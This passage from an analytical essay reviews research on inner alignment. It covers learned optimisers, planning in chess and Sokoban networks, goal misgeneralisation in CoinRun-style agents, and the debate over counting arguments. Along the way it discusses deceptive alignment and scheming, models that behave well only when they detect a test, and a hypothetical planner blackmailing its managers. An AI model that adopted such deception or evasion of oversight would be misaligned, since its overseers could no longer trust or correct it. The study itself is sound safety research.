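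These are Pope's expectations, not measurements, and they concern advances that people made. People who design a new architecture usually know what they changed and roughly why. But if AI systems make many changes in quick succession, the combined effect may be hard to follow even if each change is harmless on its own. Random pairs wouldn't reveal a problem that appears only after a dozen changes.

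How closely automated research resembles evolution depends more on how often people check the results, and what they check for, than on how much of the work AI systems do. If an automated researcher runs 1,000 experiments between human reviews, and each experiment makes 10,000 updates, then 10 million updates take place for every human correction, even if each experiment uses ordinary one-level training. If the automated researcher also chooses the rewards, and keeps the rewards whose models do best on a benchmark, the process has a separate F, a high ratio, weak supervision and many discarded models. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* similarly suggests that a system able to change its own learning process and choose its own data could create immense slack between itself and its human supervisors.

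But an AI system that writes code for experiments designed by people creates none of this. It speeds up the same outer loop, and people still decide what counts as success. Claims about how much of its research a laboratory has automated would therefore need to distinguish running experiments from choosing the criteria for their success.

### The methods compared

The scores in the table are based on developers' descriptions of their methods. The last row covers research in which AI systems also choose the rewards, rather than only helping people with experiments.

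| Method | Separate F? | Inner learning per outer step | Correction while the learner learns | What the process discards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word pretraining | No | No inner loop | Constant | Nothing |
| RLHF | No, but it uses a learned stand-in for preferences | No inner loop | Frequent | Nothing |
| Long chains of thought | No | Up to 65,536 tokens per chain in R1-Zero | Usually after the chain ends | The text of the chain |
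| Architecture search | Usually not | A training run per design | By the ordinary training loss | Most of the trained networks |
| MAML | No | A few updates per task | After a few updates | The adapted copies |
| DiscoRL and GREMLIN | Yes, though it takes in the true reward | Thousands of updates per life | During the learner's life | The agents |
| SEAL | Yes | One short training run per self-edit | After the copy has trained | The updated copies |
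| AI-run research | Possibly | One or more training runs | Depends on human review | Most experimental models |

None of the methods that developers have described in detail combines a separate F with a ratio close to a billion. Based on the published figures, Pope's conclusion about the human leap in ability still holds for current methods, including long reasoning. The features that matter for goals are more common. DiscoRL and SEAL both train learners on something other than the outer criterion, and in long reasoning a model produces thousands of tokens before it gets a score.

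Developers also combine methods. DeepSeek-R1 went through pretraining, fine-tuning on reasoning examples, reinforcement learning, more fine-tuning and a second round of reinforcement learning. Scoring each stage separately could miss a feature that appears only when stages interact, for instance if a model trained on long reasoning also wrote the data for its successor. Anyone applying this test to a new system should describe the whole pipeline, including what passes from one model to the next.

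## Whether ordinary training can produce an inner optimiser by itself

The levels compared so far are the ones developers design. But gradient descent can produce many kinds of procedure inside a network, including some that search for good actions or learn from what the model has just read. A setup designed without an inner loop could therefore acquire one during training.

Such a loop might plan, as a chess player does when comparing moves, or learn, as a child does when tasting food. Finding that a model does one doesn't show that it also does the other.

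### When training favours search

Hubinger and colleagues assume that doing well in an environment takes a minimum amount of selection among possible policies. Either the training procedure or the trained model can do this. They measure selection in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining possibilities.

Suppose training can supply P bits, and the environment consists of N situations that each need a completely different policy. Producing a model that can do x bits of search for itself uses up f(x) of the training bits. Training has to spread the rest over all N situations, whereas the model can spend its x bits on whichever situation it is in. The best choice of x is then

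x* = argmax_x [(P − f(x))/N + x]

To see how this behaves, let P be 10,000 and, purely for illustration, let f(x) = x².

| Situations (N) | Best amount of search (x*) | Bits per situation with no search | Bits per situation with the best search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1,000 | 1,002.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 100 | 125 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 100 |

With ten situations, search gives little advantage. With a thousand, a model that searches gets ten times as much selection applied to its behaviour as one that doesn't. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model. Real situations have a lot in common, so rules learned in one often work in another, which reduces the advantage of search. But search plausibly does become more useful as the number of situations grows. A few fixed rules are enough for perfect play at tic-tac-toe, but search helps more in chess because most positions are new to the player.

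They list several other conditions that favour search:

- A bias towards simple solutions. Writing down every turn through a long maze takes more space than writing down a method for solving mazes, so training with a strong enough bias might find the general method even if it only ever used one maze.
- Limited model size. A small network can't memorise much, so it has to compress. But size works in both directions, because a network also has to be large enough to contain a search procedure in the first place.
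- Memory. A model that can store intermediate results has more time to finish a long computation.
- People in the data. Predicting what people do involves reasoning about how they pursue goals, and a model might reuse that machinery to pursue goals itself.

Other conditions make a network less likely to learn search. A penalty on running time favours rules worked out in advance. Narrow tasks reduce the need for search, as does a search procedure that programmers have already built in. Gradient descent may also fail to reach a search algorithm, because it improves a network in small steps and half a search algorithm may be useless. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues added that developers used far more computing power to train most models than to run them, which made it efficient to do most of the optimisation during training.

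Long chains of thought have since weakened that last consideration. A reasoning model uses much more computing power on each problem than a model that answers immediately, and its own text serves as a memory. Language models also train on a wide variety of text written by people. Most of the conditions on the list therefore apply more strongly to language models than to the systems of 2019, which makes search more likely but doesn't show that it has arisen.

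### Why the objective might be a proxy

If training does produce a model that searches, Hubinger and colleagues argue that a bias towards simple solutions makes the model's objective likely to be a proxy for the training objective. Many objectives match the training objective on the training data, but only a few of those match it everywhere. Because there are so many proxies, some will usually have a shorter description than any objective that matches everywhere.

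A small difference in length could matter a great deal. If each extra bit made a learning method half as likely to arrive at an objective, an objective 10 bits shorter than another would be 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely. Nobody has shown that gradient descent has a bias this regular, so the argument gives a reason to expect proxies but no estimate of how often they will occur.

Hubinger and colleagues themselves say that evolution seems to differ from machine learning here. Evolution has to specify a brain through DNA, which they call an information funnel, and early humans could not have learned the missing description of genetic fitness from their surroundings. Gradient descent sets each parameter directly. They also suggest that the funnel helped to produce learning brains, because specifying a brain that works out its own behaviour takes less information than specifying the behaviour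 itself. On their account, ordinary training lacks one source of pressure towards inner optimisers and one towards proxies. That supports the narrow view, although an automatic search over network designs could bring the funnel back.

Language models also differ from early humans in that their training text contains a great deal about what people want. A model could store a short pointer to something it already understands instead of a full description of the training objective. But a model that follows the training objective only to avoid being changed, while keeping a different objective of its own, could use the same kind of pointer. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment. Description length alone doesn't distinguish it from the kind of alignment developers want.

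They also give two reasons to expect proxies, neither of which depends on description length. One is that proxies take less computation to pursue. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later, whereas a child who dislikes pain can just avoid what hurts. A penalty on running time therefore makes proxies more likely if search arises, though it also makes search itself less likely.

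The other reason is that gradient descent is likely to teach a model to pursue a proxy before teaching it to pursue the training objective through that proxy. Both require the model to predict how its actions affect the proxy, but the second also requires it to know how the proxy relates to the objective. This gives some theoretical support to Yudkowsky's claim that the first successful solutions won't pursue the outer criterion. But Hubinger and colleagues present the argument as informal, and they allow that further training may align the model.

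### A definition based on meta-learning

The essay *What is inner alignment?* defines the problem through learning. It starts from a form of meta-learning in which a model faces a series of new tasks and has to learn each one as it goes, and then removes the rewards that would normally guide this learning:

1. The model receives a new task, such as an unfamiliar game, and attempts it several times. It remembers earlier attempts but sees no rewards, only what happens.
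2. When the attempts are over, the training procedure adds up the rewards the model would have received and adjusts the parameters.
3. After many tasks, training ends and the model meets new tasks, again without rewards.

To do well, the model has to infer from its observations which outcomes training rewards. It therefore learns an implicit reward function that developers may be unable to inspect. The essay calls the model inner misaligned if this function doesn't match the desired one on the tasks the model encounters after training.

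The essay's simplest case uses slot machines that return a list of numbers, o, instead of a payout. The hidden payout is r = f(o), so the model has to learn an approximation of f and use it to choose between new machines. If the new machines return lists unlike those in training, the approximation may be wrong, and the model will then choose machines that score well by its approximation but have low payouts.

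This definition fits evolution well. Nobody receives a fitness score during their life, and selection acts only on the final result. In the food example, sweetness is the approximation to f. But the genome fixed the taste for sweetness in advance, whereas here gradient descent trains the implicit reward function and the learning procedure together.

The definition also covers language models. Suppose a model has learned to play new board games from written rules, and people then describe a game in a language it handles badly. It may misread how to win and plan well for the wrong result. Many people would call this a misunderstanding rather than misalignment, so the definition is fairly broad. But the outcome is still worrying because it combines a competent plan with a wrong goal.

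The essay suggests detecting such changes and retraining the model on the new tasks with a reward that developers trust. This may be hard to do in time if the model itself causes the change. For example, a game-playing model that uses abusive language might drive away some players and leave a group that prefers games the model misunderstands.

### Gradient descent inside a prompt

Developers who build meta-learning systems give them an inner learner on purpose, but something similar may arise from predicting text. Language models can appear to learn from examples in the prompt even though their parameters stay fixed, which is called in-context learning. Most language models are transformers, a type of network with attention layers that combine information from different positions in the text. In *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022), Johannes von Oswald and colleagues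 showed that one simplified attention layer can carry out a step of gradient descent on the examples in the prompt, and they proposed this as an explanation for in-context learning.

The simplest version takes only a little algebra. Suppose the prompt contains pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) and the task is to predict y as W·x for some unknown W. Starting from W = 0, one gradient step on half the squared error gives

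W = ηΣyᵢxᵢ

and so the prediction for a new input x is

ηΣyᵢ(xᵢx)

The prediction is a sum of the earlier answers, each weighted by how well its input matches the new one, and attention computes weighted sums. With the examples 1 → 2 and 2 → 4 and a step size of 0.2, W is 0.2 × (2 + 8) = 2, and the prediction for 3 is 6. The network has learned to double numbers without any change to its parameters. It doesn't retain what it learned, since another prompt would produce another W.

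Von Oswald and colleagues compared this construction with trained transformers and argued that training produces it in practice. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) extended the idea to next-token prediction. Its hypothesis is that the network refits a small internal model as each new token arrives and uses that model to predict the next one.

Later theoretical work supports a narrower claim. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) analyses a one-layer linear transformer trained on sequences in which each item is a fixed matrix times the previous one. It proves that the trained network performs one step of gradient descent on the context if the data meet a particular condition, but that in general it does not perform plain gradient descent. So an inner learner can arise without anyone designing it, but the best-understood examples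 are very small, and in-context learning can't always be described as gradient descent inside the network.

These inner learners also have the modest objective of fitting the numbers in the prompt. Nothing in the experiments suggests that they try to bring about any state of the world.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Chess offers clearer evidence of planning, because researchers know what to look for. Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine, normally combines a neural network with a separate search program. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network alone. The network has 109 million parameters and chooses a move in a single pass through 15 layers.

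From 900,000 puzzles, the researchers kept the 22,500 or so that this network solved and a weaker one didn't. They then changed a small detail of each position, such as one piece, and copied the network's internal activity for one square from the altered position into its processing of the original. If the output changed a lot, that square was carrying important information.

Jenner and colleagues tampered with the network's middle-layer activity at the square where the player's next move after the immediate one would land. In one layer, this lowered the log odds of the correct immediate move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the unrelated squares averaged 0.55. They also trained a simple classifier (a probe) to read that later move from the network's activity. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same method on an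 untrained network.

The result is less surprising given that the network learned from games in which an earlier version of Leela had used tree search, so it was imitating the output of a search. Training on this data rewarded the ability to look ahead internally, even though nobody specified it. Language models similarly learn to predict text by people who planned what they wrote.

Jenner and colleagues studied look-ahead along one line of play and did not test whether the network compares several. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that the network considers alternative sequences of moves and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How much it looks ahead varies greatly between positions.

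But the network doesn't always play a good move that it finds internally. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move the network would have chosen after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer had the right move but the final output was wrong. The look-ahead was still working in these positions. In 97.0% of them, the part of the network that predicts who will win even rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move the network chose.

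Most of the correct moves involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quieter move instead. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted its activity to counteract a preference for safe play, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had been getting wrong. So learned habits can override learned search. Someone who found the search and assumed it determined the network's moves would predict the wrong move in all these positions.

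### Plans in Sokoban agents

In the puzzle Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. One type of network learns the game by reinforcement learning, without any built-in planner or model of the rules. It does have memory, and it runs several rounds of internal computation before each move. It solves more puzzles when it has extra time to compute.

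Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes on the agent's internal activity for each square of the board to predict where the agent would later move and push boxes. Together, the predictions formed routes across the board. These routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the agent sometimes replaced a blocked route with a new one.

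To test whether these plans controlled behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels that could be solved by a short or a long route, then edited the agent's internal activity to represent the long one. Depending on the layer they edited, the agent took the longer route in 90% to 99% of attempts and pushed a box along the longer route in 56% to 81%. With random edits of the same size, it did so in only 28% to 34% of attempts for its own route and 4% to 32% for the box's.

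In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that a probe could predict box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. The network had learned to walk in circles at the start of a level, which gave it more time to improve its plan. But they distinguished having a plan from searching, which requires generating several plans and choosing the one with the highest predicted value. They found no sign that the network compared plans this way and concluded, with low confidence, that it did not search.

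Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the network more closely in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* and identified 59 channels that store the planned routes. Erasing the contents of these channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing those of the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. They also found connections that extend a route one square at a time, connections that remove a route when it hits an obstacle, and a mechanism through which the more strongly activated of two competing routes suppresses the other. When they cut the connections responsible for this suppression, both routes stayed active.

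Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that agentic learned optimisers exist and that this network is one. They identify the strength of activation along a route as its learned measure of value. This measure doesn't depend on the route's length, whereas the training reward subtracted 0.1 for every step. The network still usually takes the shorter route, because that route finishes connecting a box to a target sooner. The researchers used this quirk to make it take the longer of two routes.

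This is probably the clearest example so far of a difference between a learned objective and a training objective in the strict sense. The difference is harmless, since the network still pushes boxes onto targets. It arose under many of the conditions that Hubinger and colleagues listed. The network had hundreds of thousands of different levels to learn from, could carry information from one step to the next, and applied the same connections to every square, which forces it to find general rules. Bush and colleagues caution that nobody knows whether an ordinary agent would learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

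### Searching and having a goal

A system can search without having a goal of its own. A car's route planner, for example, searches for a route to whatever destination its user supplies. A trained network could likewise have a general ability to plan, which it applies to whatever objective the prompt provides. It could also plan towards a goal that training gave it and that stays the same from one prompt to the next. The danger is much greater if the goal persists in this way and covers more than the task at hand.

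The table gives the evidence for each system.

| System | Searches or plans? | An objective of its own? | Learns while running? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformers fitting number sequences | Fits a model to the prompt | Only to predict the sequence | Yes, until the prompt ends |
| Leela's network | Looks ahead, and probably compares lines | Nobody has located one that controls its moves | No evidence of it |
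| Sokoban network | Builds routes and chooses between them | Something close to one, limited to the puzzle | It improves plans, but there is no evidence that it acquires new skills |

None of these systems has a goal beyond its task. Taufeeque and colleagues consider it unresolved whether modern AI agents internally optimise a goal at all. A chain of thought may show a model weighing options, but it doesn't show whether a stable objective guides the choice.

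The last column matters for the comparison with evolution because, in Pope's terms, a network that plans corresponds to an adult thinking, while the second level in evolution's case is the process by which the adult learned. The chess and Sokoban results therefore show that ordinary training can produce planners, but they don't show that it produces anything like the learning in a human lifetime, for which in-context learning is the better candidate.

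### Whether a context can play the part of a lifetime

Pope doubts that in-context learning alone could cause an explosion in general intelligence. To support his estimate that it is within about a factor of ten of gradient descent, he cited *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*, whose title states its conclusion. He also thinks that prompting works best in situations similar to those in training, while changing the parameters can adapt a model to situations much further from them. For instance, a model trained only on text does very badly at classifying images from examples in a prompt, but further training can make it good at handling images.

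The newer results don't give a single ratio for comparing the two. Thinking at run time can be far quicker for one unfamiliar problem, although R1-Zero needed thousands of parameter updates to become good at it. In Sokoban, six extra thinking steps raised the agent's success rate by 4.7%, but going beyond 16 slightly lowered it again, so more time doesn't always help a fixed network. "Within a factor of ten" may be fair for learning a small task from a few examples, but it is too precise as a general claim.

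The theoretical work on transformers allows a rough upper limit. Suppose a network with 60 layers could make one useful gradient step in every layer for every token of a 65,536-token chain, the longest that DeepSeek allowed R1-Zero. It would make

60 × 65,536 ≈ 3.9 million

steps, about 320 times fewer than the 1.26 billion brain updates that Pope assumes for a human generation. Even this is generous, because the proof covers a single layer and a very simple kind of data.

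Generality is a bigger obstacle than speed. A newborn has to learn most of what it will know, so its experience can shape its concepts and values from the beginning, whereas a language model starts each context already trained and keeps nothing from it. Evolution's second level, learning within a lifetime, also needs a reward signal that the genome put in place, and researchers haven't found an equivalent that guides in-context learning in large models.

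Memory that lasts from one task to the next would make the comparison closer. Hubinger and colleagues considered models with such memory in 2019 and called them completely hypothetical. They suggested that a model able to build on its earlier thinking might come to understand its training objective faster than parameter updates could change its own objective. They also described a model that knows only a simple, harmless way to reach a bad goal and behaves well until it has run long enough to discover a more complicated, harmful way. Tests confined to short contexts could miss this change.

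A model therefore learns too little within a context, and keeps too little of what it learns, to repeat the sudden rise in human abilities as Pope explains it. But a context is long enough for a model to adopt a wrong goal, for example by misreading the rules of a board game.

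## How a single level of training can produce misaligned goals

The red doors example showed that a network can learn the wrong goal without searching, planning or learning anything after its training ends. Whether we should expect this from ordinary training is a separate question, and one argument for expecting it doesn't rely on evolution.

### Many functions fit the same data

Training uses a limited set of examples, and many different functions give the right answers on any such set. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a case in which two settings of a network's parameters, θ₁ and θ₂, both score well on the training data but behave differently on the test data. Training may arrive at either one, depending on inductive bias and on chance, such as the random values the parameters start from.

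One of Pope's critics, commenting on *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, illustrated the argument with a picture of many curves passing through the same few points. A small version is easy to write down. The line y = x passes through (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), and so does every curve of the form

y = x + k·x(x − 1)(x − 2)

because the added term is zero at all three points, whatever the value of k. Between the points the curves stay close together. At x = 1.5, the curve with k = 1 is only 0.375 below the line. At x = 5 it is 60 above it. Three perfect scores can't tell us which curve we have.

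The critic concluded that if the training data contain enough proxies that fail outside that data, training will very probably select one of them, unless its inductive bias is unusually helpful. On this view, the differences between gradient descent and evolution hardly matter, because both select from many candidates and the critic saw no reason to think that neural networks have such a bias.

One objection is that the argument also seems to imply that abilities wouldn't carry over to new situations. The critic replied that abilities hadn't yet carried over very well, and that when they did, it would be because the network had found patterns and methods of reasoning that work almost everywhere. But the critic thought no such pattern would pull the network's goals towards the ones we want.

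*Explaining inner alignment to myself* gives an example closer to a real product. Developers reward an assistant for buying a stapler when asked, penalise it for stealing one, and reward it for refusing to kill someone. The assistant could learn from these examples to treat similar actions alike or to treat similar outcomes alike, since both rules fit. A user then asks it to pay somebody else to commit a murder. If it learned the first rule, it treats this as another purchase and goes ahead, but if it learned the second, it refuses.

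Developers normally deal with this problem by improving the inductive bias or collecting more varied data. According to the essay, both are likely to be harder for goals. Developers can influence a goal hidden inside a learned algorithm only by influencing the whole algorithm. A capable system may also be able to tell a staged emergency from a real one, and could then learn to behave well only in the staged ones.

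### An animal that learns "red"

In the earlier food example, the animal went wrong because its reward was sweetness and not nutrition. Rewarding nutrition directly removes that gap and leaves only one level of training. Suppose the animal tells foods apart by colour. Ripe fruit is red and gives 5 units of nutrition, and leaves are green and give 2. As before, each taste moves the animal's estimate halfway to the food's actual value. After three tastes of each, it estimates 4.375 for red food and 1.75 for green, so it eats red food and does as well as possible.

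The animal then moves to a place where the only fruit is blackberries, which are red before they ripen and black afterwards. Say an unripe berry gives −1 and a ripe one gives 5. If the animal has stopped learning, it will keep picking unripe berries, as skilfully as it picked fruit before.

If the animal is still learning, eating one unripe berry lowers its estimate for red to (4.375 − 1)/2 ≈ 1.69. That is just below its estimate for green, so it switches to leaves. The correct reward has quickly removed the harmful habit, but the animal hasn't learned to eat ripe berries. Its estimate for black food is still 0, so it will never try one unless it experiments.

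### Experiments with game-playing agents

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reported the first demonstrations of this in deep reinforcement learning, using adapted video games with randomly generated levels. In one game, CoinRun, the agent starts on the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the far right. The agents trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 different levels, so they had to learn general skills rather than memorise a route.

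The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents still handled the obstacles well, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Three other experiments had similar results:

| Game | What earned reward | What changed after training | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with cheese | Reaching the cheese | The cheese was no longer always in the top right corner | Went to the corner |
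| Maze with a line | Reaching a yellow line | The maze held a red line and a yellow gem | Usually went to the gem (89% of the time) |
| Keys and Chests | Opening chests, which uses up keys | Keys outnumbered chests two to one, instead of the reverse | Collected every key before opening the last chest |

These cases differ in how clearly the agent was at fault. In the maze with a line, nothing in training favoured shape over colour, and a person might have guessed wrong too. In Keys and Chests, the reward came only from chests, but collecting keys was useful in training because keys were scarce. Some agents spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many they were carrying.

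Langosco and colleagues also looked inside the CoinRun agent. Their training method uses an "actor" that chooses moves and a "critic" that estimates future reward. The critic rated positions at the end wall highest, and a visible coin made no noticeable difference. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the actor ran through it all 114 times it got there, leaving the positions the critic rated highest. The two components had learned different proxies, neither of which was the coin. Someone who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have mispredicted its behaviour, as with the chess network whose moves didn't follow its own look-ahead.

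A low score alone doesn't show that an agent has the wrong goal, since it might just be lost. So Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation by a comparison. Let τ be the path the agent takes, p_agt(τ) the probability of that path if the agent is pursuing some goal, and p_dev(τ) its probability if the agent is only following fixed reactions to what is in front of it. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the reward is low and, on average,

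p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

They tested this on paths they had constructed in a simple grid. The calculation gave paths that led reliably to the goal's old position a probability above 99.9% of being goal-directed, and gave paths that mostly wandered about 7%. It quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so in most experiments researchers still judge goal-directedness by watching behavior.

Shah and colleagues also required that the model be able to achieve the intended goal in the new setting, and they looked for examples of other kinds. One was an agent that another team had built for a different purpose. It had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and it had learned to do this by following an expert bot. When Shah and colleagues substituted a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that one too and did far worse than if it had moved at random. It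 could observe its penalties as it received them, so it had the information it needed to stop.

In another of their environments, an agent earns a reward of 1 for each apple and loses 1 whenever a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields for protection. Some agents were trained on games of 25 steps, during which monsters were nearly always present. In games of 200 steps, these agents kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, and ate fewer apples than agents trained on the longer games. The training data contained the relevant information, since apples earned reward and shields never did, but preferring shields worked well enough in short games that training did not remove the preference.

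Their third case involves an agent that never stops learning. It earns reward by chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more of them are standing. At first the agent was so clumsy that chopping faster was always better. By the time it was good at chopping, it had cleared nearly every tree in most copies of the environment, and it got almost no reward for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. When the researchers changed the rules so that trees couldn't grow back once all were gone, the agent wiped them out. So a correct reward and constant training don't guarantee safety, because the correction can come after irreversible damage.

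### How more varied training changed the results

In CoinRun, goal generalisation improved greatly when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, and it improved further with more randomisation. Shah and colleagues also found that varied training prevented the failure in this game. The failure was harder to prevent in the maze game. When the cheese could appear anywhere in a region around the top right corner, agents did better in fully random mazes as the region grew, but they relied on location until the region was quite large.

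*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) changes what training aims at. Regret is the difference between the best possible score on a level and the score the agent actually gets. Suppose the coin is at the far right in 98% of levels, and an agent always runs to the right and misses every other coin. Its average score is

0.98 × 10 = 9.8

out of a possible 10. Training that maximises the average has only 0.2 left to gain, so it may well stop near there. But on the other 2% of levels the agent's regret is 10, the largest possible. A method that minimises the worst regret would concentrate on exactly those levels.

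The paper shows that goal misgeneralisation is possible when training approximately maximises the average, but not when it minimises the worst expected regret. In experiments on small grids, standard training on randomised levels produced misgeneralisation. Existing regret-based methods were more robust, although they didn't always find the policy the theory requires. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) proposes another remedy, using feedback from a language model.

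Each of these remedies for CoinRun depends on somebody having made levels in which the coin is elsewhere. Shah and colleagues point out that many features of the world stay fixed throughout training. They imagine an assistant that learned to arrange social events for a user named Alice before the COVID-19 pandemic. She always met her friends in restaurants, so the assistant may have learned to book restaurants rather than to arrange what she prefers. A few extra training examples might fix this if somebody thought of pandemics beforehand, but researchers often fail to anticipate such changes even in image classification.

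### Counting the wrong functions

The experiments show that ordinary training can pick the wrong goal. The many-functions argument was meant to show that it probably will. In its simplest form, the argument is that there are more wrong functions than right ones, so training will probably find a wrong one. Belrose and Pope (2024) criticize this kind of counting argument in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They target a version about deceptive AI systems, but their main objection applies more widely.

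They construct a parallel argument with a conclusion that everyone knows to be false. Consider a network that learns to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 10,000² = 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers. If the network trains on 992 problems, the number of functions that get all of those right is

19,999^(100,000,000 − 992)

Almost all of these functions give nonsense on the remaining problems. If training picked one of them at random, the network would get about one in 19,999 new problems right. But real networks trained on this task generalise to problems outside their training data.

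The same reasoning predicts that larger networks should generalise worse, since they can represent more functions, but in practice they usually generalise better. Networks can also represent functions that fit the training data and generalise badly. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained networks to do well on the training data and badly on other data. The resulting networks had nearly perfect training scores but did no better than chance on new examples, and their parameters were often close to those of networks that generalised well. Gradient descent could have reached one of these bad solutions in ordinary training, but it didn't without deliberate encouragement.

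Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every possibility the same probability if we have no reason to favour any. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) uses Bertrand's paradox, a classic puzzle, to explain the problem with this principle. In the puzzle, an equilateral triangle has its corners on a circle, and a random straight line runs from one point on the circle to another. How likely is the line to be longer than a side of the triangle?

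- If we choose the two end points at random, the probability is 1/3.
- If we choose a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius, the probability is 1/2.
- If we choose the line's midpoint at random inside the circle, the probability is 1/4.

We can't answer the question without knowing how the line is chosen. Likewise, we can't predict what training will produce from the claim that "most possible goals are bad" unless we know how training selects goals. In a discussion below the essay, its author gave a biological example. Hardly any of the possible genomes that would build something at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs. Yet legs are common among intelligent animals because the process that produced these animals favoured legs.

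A commenter objected that however one defines the space of possible minds, friendly goals take up very little of it unless one builds in a lot of specific information. The author agreed that counting should carry some weight in what we expect, a milder position than Belrose and Pope's, but thought it should carry less weight the further the count is from how developers train systems.

### How parameters map to behaviour

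Evan Hubinger, first author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, replied that Belrose and Pope should have counted parameter settings instead of functions. Training chooses parameters, and many different settings can produce the same function. A simple function usually has many more such settings than a complicated one.

Suppose a computer file of 100 bits has to reproduce some training data. A general rule takes up 20 bits, and the other 80 can be anything, so 2⁸⁰ files contain the rule. A table that stores the training answers takes up 50 bits. The other 50 can determine its answers to new questions, or do nothing, so there are 2⁵⁰ such files. Although the rule is a single function and the table can be completed in many ways, files with the rule are still about a billion (2³⁰) times as common. By this count, we should expect networks to generalise, and they do.

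One side of the debate answered that results about variable-length programs may not apply to a network, because its structure, size and running time are fixed. A correct calculation would start from the distribution that developers use to set the initial parameters, and calling that calculation a counting argument would be misleading.

Pope had made a related reply to the critic with the curves. He thinks that most of a learning method's inductive bias comes from how its parameters map to behaviour, and that mapping differs enormously between genomes and networks. This is a good reason not to infer a network's bias from evolution's results. But the critic had asked for a reason to think that the network's bias is a good one, and Pope's argument doesn't provide it.

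Once everyone weights functions by how easily training reaches them, they disagree about which goals are easy to reach. One commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay argued that specifying a good goal takes up space, whereas "pursue some goal or other" leaves that space free to contain anything. Another thought that bad generalisations would outweigh good ones under any reasonable estimate of a network's bias. A third asked why the same reasoning doesn't rule out image classifiers, or assistants that follow instructions in languages not used in their instruction-following training. The third also pointed to CoinRun, where agents trained with 2% of the coins out of place mostly learned to go to the coin, although countless strange rules fit the same training set.

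That is a strong reply to anyone who relies only on the number of wrong functions. However, most of the successes that Belrose and Pope describe involve new examples of the same kind as the training examples, and the original CoinRun agents also handled new levels well as long as the coin was at the end. Belrose and Pope also cite research in which good training performance predicted good performance on rather different data, but a reader noted that the main graph in that research seems to compare two sets of test scores and leaves out training scores.

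Belrose and Pope write that deep learning favours networks that "generalize the way humans want". Another commenter disagreed, and thought that inductive biases have nothing to do with what people want. On this view, developers have become fairly good at guessing how a network will generalise, and when it goes wrong they collect different data and try again. This explanation fits the experiments better. A bias towards simple patterns presumably led the CoinRun agents to run to the right, and the same bias helped them once the training data made the coin matter.

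### Claims about deliberate deception

Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously in future AI systems is perhaps 0.1% or less. Scheming is roughly what Hubinger and colleagues called deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well in training to protect a goal of its own. The figure therefore covers only one kind of inner misalignment and doesn't apply to agents like those in CoinRun, which weren't deceptive.

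The counting argument that Belrose and Pope criticise comes from Joe Carlsmith's report on scheming. The argument is that a system needs a fairly specific goal to do its task honestly, while almost any long-term goal could give it a reason to pretend. Carlsmith told them that he finds a vaguer version more convincing, though he admits it is "not especially principled". In that version, there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight. Belrose and Pope reply that there also seem to be many ways for a network to memorise its data and learn nothing general.

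They also question whether an AI system would have a goal that is separate from the rest of it. Suppose a hospital's planning system has a language model suggest treatment plans, scores each one for the risk of a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest score. If the system considered a vast number of plans, they would expect it to choose something like endlessly cleaning the operating theatre, because that exploits quirks in the scoring. They wouldn't expect it to blackmail the management into cancelling surgery, as it might if its goal were to avoid lawsuits. This is a fair warning against reading too much into an internal score, although the planner in the example is weak and only picks from a list of suggestions.

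Evidence about ordinary goal misgeneralisation doesn't easily carry over to scheming, or the reverse. Training on more varied levels worked in CoinRun because an agent that just runs to the right scores badly when the coin is elsewhere. A schemer would score well on those levels too, since it does whatever training rewards. Shah and colleagues make this point by comparing an AI system that does what its designers intended with one that only pretends to, which behaves identically in training. Conversely, a good argument that scheming is unlikely doesn't make ordinary misgeneralisation, as in the animal that learned "red", any less likely.

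### People and their own reward

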